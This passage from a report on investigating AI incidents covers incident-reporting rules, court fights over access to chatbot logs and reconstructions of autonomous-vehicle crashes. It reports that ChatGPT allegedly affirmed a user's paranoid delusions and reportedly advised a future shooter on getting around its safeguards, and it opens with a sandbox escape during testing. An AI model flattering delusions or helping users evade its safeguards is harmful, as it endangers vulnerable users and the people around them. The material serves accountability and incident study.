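The answers could change what the incident means. If the sandbox had an obvious hole and the instructions rewarded success by any means, the incident mainly shows careless testing, and other developers can fix their own test environments fairly quickly. If the sandbox was strong and the instructions were ordinary, the models themselves are a greater worry, including outside tests.

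Outsiders later learned some of this from Axios' report on the earlier warning signs and from the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. But the investigators needed OpenAI's consent, so another company could refuse access after a similar incident.

### Broader reporting and its costs

Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report to depend on how much the government and the public would learn about risk from a report. Unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and security failures would all qualify, even if they caused no harm. This fits the purpose of reporting better than the current definition, because officials would mostly have heard about an event that caused mass deaths from the news already. They also want reporting to cover models that a company uses only internally, since these are often more capable than its public models and may run with fewer safeguards.

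"Unexpected" is a vague trigger for reporting. Researchers who test new models see unexpected behaviour every week, and a cautious company might report all of it. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside companies, where staff must check large numbers of automatic alerts. They also ask whether a failure that keeps recurring is one incident or many. Arnold and Llerena propose letting a regulator narrow or widen the categories as it learns which reports are useful. That is sensible, but companies would need to know the current categories before an incident happens.

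The burden on companies depends mostly on what a report must contain. A two-paragraph notice costs very little compared with training a large model, so cost is a weak objection to a broad duty to send one. A full account of causes is expensive, and in the first days it can distract the engineers trying to contain the problem. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest a short notice first and a detailed report once the company has dealt with the event, or when officials ask. For less urgent matters, companies could report at regular intervals. The EU rules stage reports in a similar way.

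Confidentiality is a harder problem because a detailed report may include trade secrets, private conversations or a security flaw that attackers could still use. Companies will report more candidly if they trust the recipient to protect this material. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports. This would work well for counting how often a kind of failure occurs, but it would be nearly useless for investigating one person's death, which requires the exact model version, the dates and the conversation. A law could reasonably allow anonymous summaries for minor events and still require identifiable records after a serious injury.

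Too much secrecy also keeps information from people who could use it. Some state laws restrict what an agency may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal models, and Arnold and Llerena give the example of information that stays with an Illinois agency that lacks the means to act on it. After the Hugging Face breach, people outside government, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, raised many of the most useful questions because they could discuss the published facts openly.

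The most serious objection to a reporting duty is that it can encourage companies not to look for risks. If a company has to report only what its own risk assessments reveal, it can do fewer or less thorough assessments. Arnold and Llerena propose a minimum standard for the assessments. Deadlines that start when a company "becomes aware" of an incident create a similar incentive to monitor less. Even a diligent company will miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Users and relatives therefore need a way to report directly to an authority, which SB 53 provides for critical safety incidents.

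Logging duties reduce this incentive, because a company that must keep records can't avoid creating evidence by choosing not to look. Under the EU's liability rules, a court can presume a defect when a company withholds evidence it has, but a company that never logged a conversation has no log to withhold. The claimant can still argue that the case is excessively difficult to prove, but must show, without the records that might have helped, that a defect is likely. Until the AI Act's logging rules start to apply in December 2027, many companies can decide how much of that evidence to create.

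## Disputes over access to private conversations

A saved conversation is often the best evidence of what a chatbot did, but it may also be among the most private things its user has written. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) notes that people turn to chatbots for companionship and for advice on mental health and legal problems. Investigators often most need the messages that users would least want strangers to read, such as those describing a delusion or a plan for suicide. These messages may also describe relatives, colleagues and former partners who never agreed to appear in them.

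After a death, many people may want access to the same conversation. The user's family want to know what happened. The user's estate and anyone the user hurt may need the record to sue. Police want it as evidence of a crime, a coroner wants it to help explain the death, and a regulator wants it to find out whether other users are at risk. Journalists may want to publish it. The company can usually read it already, and may quote from it in its own defence.

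Courts must decide separately whether a company has to produce a record of a private conversation, meaning give it to the other side in a lawsuit or to an investigator, and whether the public may read it. Privacy is a much stronger argument against publication than against production, because a court can let a few people read a record and punish them if they pass it on.

### The Adams estate and the missing chats

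In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. That December, her estate sued OpenAI, its business partner Microsoft and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's paranoid delusions for months and told him that his mother was watching him (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). The complaint describes the case as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case*).

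Some of the conversations are public because Soelberg posted several hours of videos of himself scrolling through them. In the videos, ChatGPT tells him that he isn't mentally ill and agrees that people are conspiring against him. The videos show no specific conversation about killing his mother or himself. The estate says that OpenAI has declined to provide the full history.

Nobody can tell from the videos alone how typical the filmed replies are, because Soelberg chose what to film and may have preferred the replies that agreed with him. The missing conversations might show ChatGPT encouraging violence. They might also show it urging him to see a mental health professional, which it never did, according to the lawsuit.

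OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not address the merits of the allegations. According to *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, a page on the news aggregator Particle.news, the estate alleges in its complaint that OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement as its reason for withholding the chats. The page also cites an Ars Technica report that OpenAI has no clear policy on what happens to users' data after they die. Public reports don't make clear what the agreement covers or whether the estate has since received the chats.

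Adams never used ChatGPT, so her estate has no account to export conversations from. Unless Soelberg's estate can supply his conversations, the Adams estate needs OpenAI's consent or a court order. OpenAI has some reason to be careful, because giving a dead person's conversations to anyone with a grievance could easily expose people who had nothing to do with the death. But in the Raine case, OpenAI relied on a "full reading" of the chat history to argue that ChatGPT had not caused the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). If a full reading is necessary in that case, the Adams estate has a good argument that it needs one too.

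### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

The largest known order to produce chatbot conversations came in a copyright case, not an injury case. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for training ChatGPT on their work without permission. In July 2025 they asked the court for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, with names and other private details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The random sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 but excluded OpenAI's business, education and API customers (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025)).

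OpenAI then wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, but in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports.

If a company runs the search, people investigating harm can't check what it missed or calculate how common a behaviour is among all conversations. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, OpenAI's first search missed most of the transcripts the company eventually supplied. National Law Review observes that an offer to run the search can shift control over the evidence as well as reduce the work.

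OpenAI argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a confidentiality order. The comparison has some force, since most people in the sample had no connection with the lawsuit and no say in it. Stein nevertheless found that Wang had adequately weighed their privacy against the value of the evidence. He cited three protections: the reduction from 120 million conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. Under that court order, only the newspapers' lawyers and expert analysts could see the conversations, and they could not disclose them without permission or use them commercially.

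Once a company has prepared such a sample, other parties are likely to ask for it. By December 2025 OpenAI was also contesting an order to give the same conversations to the plaintiffs in a related class action, according to an OpenAI memorandum (2025). In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

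The law professor Matthew Sag told Bloomberg Law that he "absolutely" expects similar requests in lawsuits over psychological harm. If a harmful reply occurs once in every 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples, which could be enough to show that the reply was not unique to one user. But OpenAI has kept tens of billions of conversations, so the sample would include few, if any, from a particular person who died, and nobody should be able to recognise them. The sample also leaves out API customers, so it can't show how companion apps built on OpenAI's models behave.

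### The Tumbler Ridge ruling

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she had opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

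OpenAI and Altman asked the court to seal the chat logs, which would let only the judge and the parties read them. The plaintiffs had proposed redactions, so they evidently had the logs already, and the dispute was about publication. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the logs as a whole and ordered their release on 8 December.

In federal courts in California, anyone who wants to seal a filing closely connected with the merits of a case must give "compelling reasons". For other filings, "good cause" is enough. *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from a copyright case against Anthropic, sets out both tests. Corley held OpenAI to the stricter "compelling reasons" test.

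| Argument for secrecy | Corley's answer |
|---|---|
| The court should seal all the logs | A blanket request was "particularly inappropriate", because media coverage had already made many of the conversations public |
| British Columbia's privacy law protects the shooter's information | The reference to this law was vague, and in more than a month nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest |
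| Canadian police are still investigating the shooting | Neither the police nor the province had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it |
| The US Stored Communications Act prohibits the disclosure of users' electronic communications | OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT |
| The court should redact possible sexual content involving a minor (the plaintiffs' request) | ChatGPT's replies to someone who had identified herself as a minor were a central issue in the case |

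Corley agreed to withhold conversations with tactical advice or operational guidance on making explosives or other weapons. The parties have 14 days to meet and work out a narrow proposal for filing these conversations under seal. Some identifying information also stays secret, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026).

The judge's ruling on the Stored Communications Act could affect other cases, because companies can cite the Act whenever someone asks for a user's messages. But she found only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies, so another company might make a better argument, or another judge might disagree with her.

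Her point about the lack of objections is less convincing. Van Rootselaar, her mother and her brother are dead, and other people she mentioned may not know that they appear in the logs, so a month without objections is weak evidence that publication wouldn't hurt them. Redacting their names would protect them better than waiting for them to come forward.

Publication will at least let outsiders check what the press has reported. The magazine Mother Jones described some of the conversations in the autumn, relying partly on unnamed sources. It reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and had advised her on how to get around its safeguards. Readers of the logs will see whether ChatGPT also refused her requests or urged her to get help. It isn't clear whether the redactions cover the advice about safeguards, which other people could misuse.

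Whether OpenAI was negligent depends partly on what its staff and automatic checks had detected by June 2025, who decided to ban the account, and why nobody called the police. The complete logs aren't enough to determine this, so the plaintiffs also need the company's internal records, including anything that could have linked the second account to the first.

A more specific request for secrecy can succeed. Canadian Lawyer reports that an Ontario court let OpenAI seal certain excerpts and one document to protect its competitive position. The public could still read most of the record, and the plaintiffs' representatives could review the sealed parts under protective conditions. The court also considered that the sealed material had little bearing on public accountability. That argument would be much harder to make about a chatbot's replies to someone who went on to kill eight people.

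For families who sue, the risk that a child's conversations will become public rises as the case proceeds. In another case against Anthropic, Magistrate Judge van Keulen (2025) described a New York ruling that documents related to discovery, the stage when the two sides exchange evidence, carry only "a low presumption of public access". A family can therefore obtain a child's conversations without making them public. If the family later relies on them in a filing about the merits, it will need compelling reasons to keep them secret, at least in California's federal courts.

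### Coroners and a dead child's data in the United Kingdom

In the UK, a coroner investigating a child's death can get the child's online records through Ofcom, the communications regulator, without having to sue anyone. The Chief Coroner's guidance, *Obtaining information regarding the use of online services* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), explains how this works under the Online Safety Act.

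The coroner first asks Ofcom to send the company a data preservation notice. Since 30 September 2025, Ofcom has had to send one once the coroner supplies certain details (Ofcom's *Statement*). The company must then keep everything it holds about the child. The Chief Coroner advises asking the family early for email addresses and usernames, because some companies delete data very quickly. A notice can't recover data the company or the child has already deleted, and it may miss accounts the family didn't know about.

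To read the records, the coroner sends Ofcom a separate formal notice, and Ofcom requires the company to supply them. The records can cover what the child saw, how an algorithm came to show it, whether the child paused on it or shared it, and what the child posted. They can also include a living person's account if, for example, it contains evidence of bullying. The Chief Coroner suggests limiting the request to certain dates, and sometimes asking for a description of how an algorithm works instead of its code. The coroner then decides which documents the family and other interested people may see, and redacts them where necessary.

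Coroners have asked for records to be preserved far more often than they have asked to see them. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) lists 119 preservation requests between 30 September 2025 and 29 May 2026, but only 13 requests for the records themselves since April 2024. Companies responded to all of them, though a company that finds no account can presumably comply by telling Ofcom so.

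Parliament has since moved to make preservation nearly automatic through Jools' Law. The law is named after Jools Sweeney, who died aged 14 in 2022 and whose mother campaigned for it (SoGlos' *'No platform gets a free pass'*). It was an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Investigators should check whether this part of the Act is in force.

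In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the minister, Baroness Levitt, told the House of Lords that the government wanted a preservation notice for every child aged five or over who dies, unless online activity is clearly irrelevant to the death. She also proposed cutting the first preservation period from a year to six months, because the notices would preserve many messages from other people. Baroness Kidron, who had campaigned with bereaved parents, objected that 45% of inquests take longer than six months. Levitt replied that a coroner could simply extend the period. Kidron's worry seems justified, since a busy coroner can forget a deadline. Keeping living people's messages unread for longer is also a fairly small intrusion compared with losing the only record of what happened.

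These powers cover only some chatbots. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Many companion apps could meet all three conditions. In that case, a coroner could get a child's social media records through Ofcom, but not the child's conversations with the app, where the child may have written most openly.

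A chatbot that searches the web is a harder case. Ofcom says the Act's main safety duties don't cover one-to-one replies that involve neither a search nor sharing with other users, but it is unclear whether a coroner could obtain such replies from a service the Act otherwise covers. Two Acts passed in April 2026 let ministers extend the rules to more chatbots through secondary legislation, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*. But a new duty to remove illegal content would not necessarily give coroners access to conversations.

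Coroners still have their older, general power to demand evidence directly, which also covers adults' deaths, but it may be hard to use against a US company that says US law forbids disclosure. Kidron read out a letter in which another minister admitted that the interpretation of the Stored Communications Act "is not settled" and said that talks with companies were continuing. Corley's ruling gives coroners an argument that the Act may not protect conversations with a chatbot, but it does not oblige any company to answer a British coroner.

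### Safeguards and whom they suit

A protective order is usually the best safeguard when someone needs the complete, identifiable record. It keeps the evidence intact, and the court can punish anyone who leaks it. But it works only if everyone who sees the record obeys it, so the court should keep that group small.

Redaction suits records that more people will read. It works well for removing details readers don't need, such as a stranger's phone number or instructions for making a weapon, but badly when someone removes whole conversations as irrelevant. A teenager's late-night questions about homework may look harmless, yet an investigator may need them to see how much time the teenager spent with the chatbot. If the company does the redacting, it also gains the same control over the evidence as when it runs the search.

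De-identification removes names and other identifying details. Like anonymised incident reports, de-identified conversations are more useful for questions about many users, such as how often a model encourages a delusion, than for questions about one death. The process is also imperfect. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* describes researchers who examined 1,000 leaked ChatGPT conversations, totalling about 43 million words, and found full names, addresses and ID numbers. Software can remove many such details, but a user who mentions their job, their town and a brother's trial may be easy to recognise without a name. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Law he thought it very unlikely that lawyers bound by a court order would try to identify anyone. De-identified conversations are therefore reasonably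 safe under a protective order, but much less safe on the open internet.

A neutral examiner is an independent person, appointed by the court or by agreement, who reads the whole record and passes on only the relevant parts. This can help when a company says that most of a record is irrelevant and the other side doesn't trust the company to decide what is relevant. The process takes time and money, and the examiner may not recognise what matters, so both sides should be able to question what the examiner leaves out.

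| Who is asking | What they usually need | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The user's family or estate | The complete conversations | Protective order in a lawsuit; redaction of other people's details before wider sharing |
| Someone the user hurt, or their estate | Everything that bears on the harm, including replies that favour the company | Protective order; a neutral examiner if the company disputes relevance |
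| Police | The identifiable record, quickly | Legal limits on the accounts and dates they may search |
| Coroner | The period before the death | A request limited by date; redaction before others see it |
| Regulator | A pattern across many users | A random, de-identified sample that the regulator keeps confidential |
| Press and public | Enough to judge the company and the court | Redacted court filings |
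| The company, in its own defence | It already has the record | A duty to give the other side the full conversations it quotes from |

In the Adams estate's case, a protective order would probably resolve most of the privacy objection. The estate's lawyers and experts could read all of Soelberg's conversations from the months before the killing, and a neutral examiner could decide any dispute about older ones. The public would see only what the two sides later filed in court, after redaction.

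## Reconstructing a physical accident

After a physical accident, investigators often have several records of the same few seconds from devices with different owners, such as a car's sensors, a school's security camera and a remote worker's computer. They combine these records into one timeline and compare it with the scene and the injuries. Then they ask what change would have prevented the harm.

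### Building the timeline

Each device has its own clock, and some clocks are wrong by several seconds. Investigators choose one clock as the reference and look for an event that appears in two records. Suppose a school bus camera shows a car stopping at 7:55:10, and the car's own log shows it stopping at 7:55:06. If the car's clock is the reference, investigators subtract four seconds from the bus camera's times. They then compare a later event in both records, such as the car moving off, to check whether one clock runs faster than the other. Time zones can cause bigger errors. The Waymo car in Austin was on Central Time and the remote worker in Michigan was on Eastern Time, so two entries from the same moment could have timestamps an hour apart.

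Next, investigators sort the entries into columns:

- what the sensors recorded;
- what the software classified it as;
- what the software decided;
- what the machine did;
- what people did.

A mismatch between columns suggests where the fault is. If the sensors recorded a child but the software labelled her as a parked car, the fault is probably in recognition. If the label was right but the car kept going, investigators should look at how the software plans the car's movements. If the software sent a command to brake hard but the car barely slowed, they should examine the brakes.

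NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, is a good model for what to request. In it, NHTSA asks for all video from 30 seconds before a possible violation until 30 seconds after it, and all video of any remote worker's involvement. Waymo must also produce a synchronised composite of the video, the car's planned path, the paths the car predicted for other road users, and everyone's speed. If the composite doesn't explain a decision, Waymo must add views that do. NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for an incomplete answer. Investigators without such powers can still request the same material. They should also ask for the data behind the composite, because the company decides how to draw it.

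Outside evidence matters because a machine's log contains only what its sensors and software registered. If the software failed to detect a child in the road, the log will not show one.

Last, investigators change one thing at a time in the timeline and ask whether the harm would still have occurred. They should do this for every column, because the last person to make a mistake is usually the easiest to blame, but changing something else may be a cheaper or more reliable way to prevent the harm.

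### Tempe, second by second

The best-known timeline of this kind comes from the NTSB's 2019 report on the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test vehicle, a Volvo SUV with a human operator at the wheel, hit and killed her. The car's sensors included radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

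| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | What the software or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Predicted that it would stay out of the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Treated it as stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Treated it as stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between stationary and moving along the next lane |
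| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Treated it as stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Found that steering around it was no longer possible, and held back any response for one second |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle | Began to slow down and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | The operator took the wheel |
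| 0.7 after impact | 37 mph | | The operator braked |

The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the collision, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. The SUV was about 170 feet away 2.6 seconds before the collision, and a hard stop from 45 mph takes roughly 100 feet.

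Uber had added the one-second pause to stop the vehicle from braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. A camera inside the SUV showed that the operator was looking down for much of the trip and looked up about a second before impact. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme.

Investigators could therefore identify several changes that might have saved Herzberg. The operator could have watched the road. Uber could have kept the tracking history, removed the pause, or left on Volvo's emergency braking, which it had disabled while its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on, and the SUV avoided the collision in 17. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Investigators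 with only the cabin video would have found the same probable cause, but they would not have had the classifications shown in the table.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

No comparable table exists yet for the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin. The NTSB's preliminary account gives one clock time, about 7:55 a.m., and the order of most events. The road had two through-lanes in each direction and no divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

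| What happened | What investigators still need to know |
|---|---|
| The bus stopped in the right westbound lane, with red lights flashing and both stop arms out | How clearly the signals showed in the car's cameras |
| The Waymo car, with nobody inside, was heading east in the left through-lane and was the first vehicle to stop | What the software had classified the bus as |
| Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it | Whether they blocked the car's view or affected its predictions |
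| The car sent a remote worker the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" | The exact time, and what images came with the prompt |
| Another passenger vehicle passed, in the right eastbound lane | Whether this happened while the worker was looking |
| The worker, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No" | What the worker saw, and for how long |
| The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out | Why the software acted on the answer |
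| A passenger vehicle behind the car did the same | Whether its driver was following the car's lead |

The Waymo car was the fifth of six vehicles to pass the bus. Reuters reported that the passing vehicles led the car to send its prompt. The NTSB does not make that connection, and its account leaves unclear whether the first three vehicles passed before or after the car sent the prompt. A timeline accurate to the second would establish the order, but not why the car sent the prompt.

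The stop-arm footage shows a car that stops for a bus and then drives off too early. The car's speed and position data would show the same thing, and many of the incidents from the previous autumn would look the same. Waymo had already explained those incidents in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes a feature that keeps cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way.

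An investigator with only the footage and the driving data would probably have concluded that this fault had returned in January. The record of the exchange with Novi suggests instead that the car stopped, sent a question and moved off after a wrong answer. Waymo could correct the earlier fault by changing how the software weighs blocking a bus against staying put, but that change would not stop a worker from giving a wrong answer or the software from relying on it.

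Stopping at the worker would also be a mistake, because the wrong "No" is one event in the sequence. Investigators have to explain both why the worker gave it and why it was enough to set the car moving. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes further than the evidence, since the NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on how seven companies use remote staff, Waymo says its software can reject a remote worker's suggestion. Markey's staff reasonably think the car's passing of the bus in Austin casts doubt on that safeguard. They also suggest that a slow connection may have given the worker outdated information. Waymo reports a one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US staff, which could hardly explain a wrong answer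 about a bus that was still stopped with its arms out. A much longer delay could explain it, so investigators need to know the actual delay that morning.

A poor image might explain the answer better. The car was facing east in clear weather about half an hour after sunrise, so glare is worth checking, although no public evidence shows it played a part. Workload is another possibility. Waymo told California's utilities regulator in a filing that cars asking for confirmation at a dark traffic signal wait until a worker responds. During a blackout in December 2025, requests rose far above normal and affected response times. Investigators should find out how many requests the Novi worker was handling.

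The five human drivers who also passed the bus may have ignored the law, or the signals may have been hard to see from some lanes. Investigators could test the second explanation by parking the same bus in the same place at the same hour and filming its signals from each lane.

Several changes would have prevented this passing. The worker could have given the right answer, or Waymo could have programmed the car to stay put while its own cameras detected an extended stop arm. The simplest change was a pause in service that the school district had demanded weeks earlier. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, in School Transportation News, reports that the district wanted Waymo's cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until Waymo fixed the fault. Waymo refused, and the January passing happened well inside the morning window. A pause would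 have lost Waymo business and left some passengers without a ride, but it would have prevented the passing even if nobody knew the cause of the fault.

### Did the software fix work?

According to a letter from the Austin school district (Austin ISD) that NHTSA has published, five of the autumn's 19 illegal passings in Austin happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November 2025 reassuring the district about its software updates. Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet, because Waymo says it installed it gradually between 5 and 17 November, so the passings don't prove that the update failed. Investigators can only tell which cars had it by matching each passing to the software version on that car at that moment. NHTSA has asked Waymo for this information in a letter.

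Later incidents are harder to explain away. In early December the district lent Waymo seven school buses from different makers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. The district official who arranged the test told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed, and the January passing came after those.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported the update complete. The inquiry will also look for the causes of these later incidents. The exchange with Novi suggests that these causes may differ from the original one. If they do, the update could have worked as designed and still left children at risk.

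Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it. Koopman points out that Austin produced so many reports mainly because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the original inquiry, began with a media report of one Waymo vehicle passing a stopped bus in Atlanta.

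A fair test would divide the number of illegal passings by the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA has asked for the second number. Koopman offers a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's record with school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

Investigators can use the software history to answer another of Koopman's questions, whether the fault was old or new. Waymo says that the behaviour appeared only with the August 2025 release. Its cars had passed 100 million miles of driving that July, so those miles are weak evidence of how the updated software would behave around school buses. Investigators should attribute any safety record only to the software versions that produced it.

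### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

Eleven days after the Austin passing, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. The main dispute in this case is about the last step of the method, because Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit her harder.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the scene from a school security camera and the car's own cameras. At about 8:30 a.m. the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A student got out of the last one, went around its front and hurried across the road behind a large SUV. The car braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A remote worker in Novi called 911.

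NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB says it was waiting in the queue. The difference matters for judging how predictable the danger was, since children often get out of cars queuing outside a school. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) notes that the police reported no injuries, though Waymo later reported minor injuries, which the NTSB also lists. The girl did not need an ambulance.

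Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If the figures are right, the car's quick reaction probably spared the girl a worse injury.

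The NTSB confirms the approach speed but gives no impact speed, so the figure of "under 6 mph" still comes only from Waymo. Investigators could check it against the school's footage. Even a fairly crude camera can show the difference between 6 mph, about 9 feet a second, and 14 mph, about 20 feet a second.

The comparison with a human is more debatable, because it depends on what the imagined driver was doing before the girl appeared. Waymo refers to a driver "in this same situation", which suggests one also travelling at 17 mph. That speed was within the 25 mph limit, but the crash happened only about 40 feet beyond a 15 mph zone, as children were arriving for school. NHTSA opened its inquiry to examine whether the car had shown appropriate caution there, which is a question about its speed before it detected anyone.

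By a rough calculation, the Waymo car would have stopped before it reached the girl if it had begun braking at the same spot and equally hard, but from 15 mph instead of 17. When a car brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over each foot of road. In slowing from 17 to 6 mph, the car reduced that square from 289 to 36, a drop of 253. At 15 mph the square is only 225, so the same braking would have brought it to zero in a shorter distance.

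The same calculation applies to Waymo's hypothetical human driver. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph reduces the square of the speed by 93. A driver with equally slow reactions who was passing the queue at 10 mph would have hit the girl at less than 3 mph, or more likely missed her, because a slower car also covers less ground before the driver reacts. A driver doing the full 25 mph would have hit her much harder than Waymo's car did.

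Both sides can therefore be right. The software seems to have reacted faster than a person would, and a more cautious approach might have prevented the collision. The point of impact supports the second claim. The girl came from the car's left and the car struck her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her.

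To settle the question, investigators would need the assumptions in Waymo's model, data on how fast people drive on that street at drop-off time, and the rules the software follows near schools. NHTSA has asked Waymo about several of these, including how its cars detect school zones and groups of children. It also asked where any remote worker was and how long the connection delay was, which it had not asked in its earlier letter on school buses. The published copy of Waymo's response shows the questions, but the answers appear to be missing. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has announced a conclusion on the crash.

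### Why investigators need the raw recordings

The Santa Monica investigators had footage from the school's camera as well as Waymo's. In an earlier San Francisco crash, officials relied heavily on what the company involved in that crash showed and told them, and at first they missed the most serious part of what happened.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

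Cruise met officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw video that ended when the car first stopped, but Cruise said it had played the full recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging and had not told officials about it. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

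The missing seconds changed the likely cause of the accident as well as its severity. A human driver and the car's very short time to react mostly explain what happened up to the first stop. The dragging was a separate software failure. Engineers at Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as an impact to the car's side, so it ordered the car to pull over when it should have stayed stopped. Investigators could not have found that fault from a clip that ended at the first stop.

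An investigator should ask for the original files from every camera, with their time stamps and hashes, and should choose the start and end points of the footage without the company's help. Watching a video over someone else's screen share is not a substitute. In its 2025 letter to Waymo, NHTSA demanded video of a crash until the car had come to a stable stop, and it counted anything relevant to safety after the first impact as part of the event. Benavides v. Tesla also shows why a company's own account isn't enough.

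### Medical software

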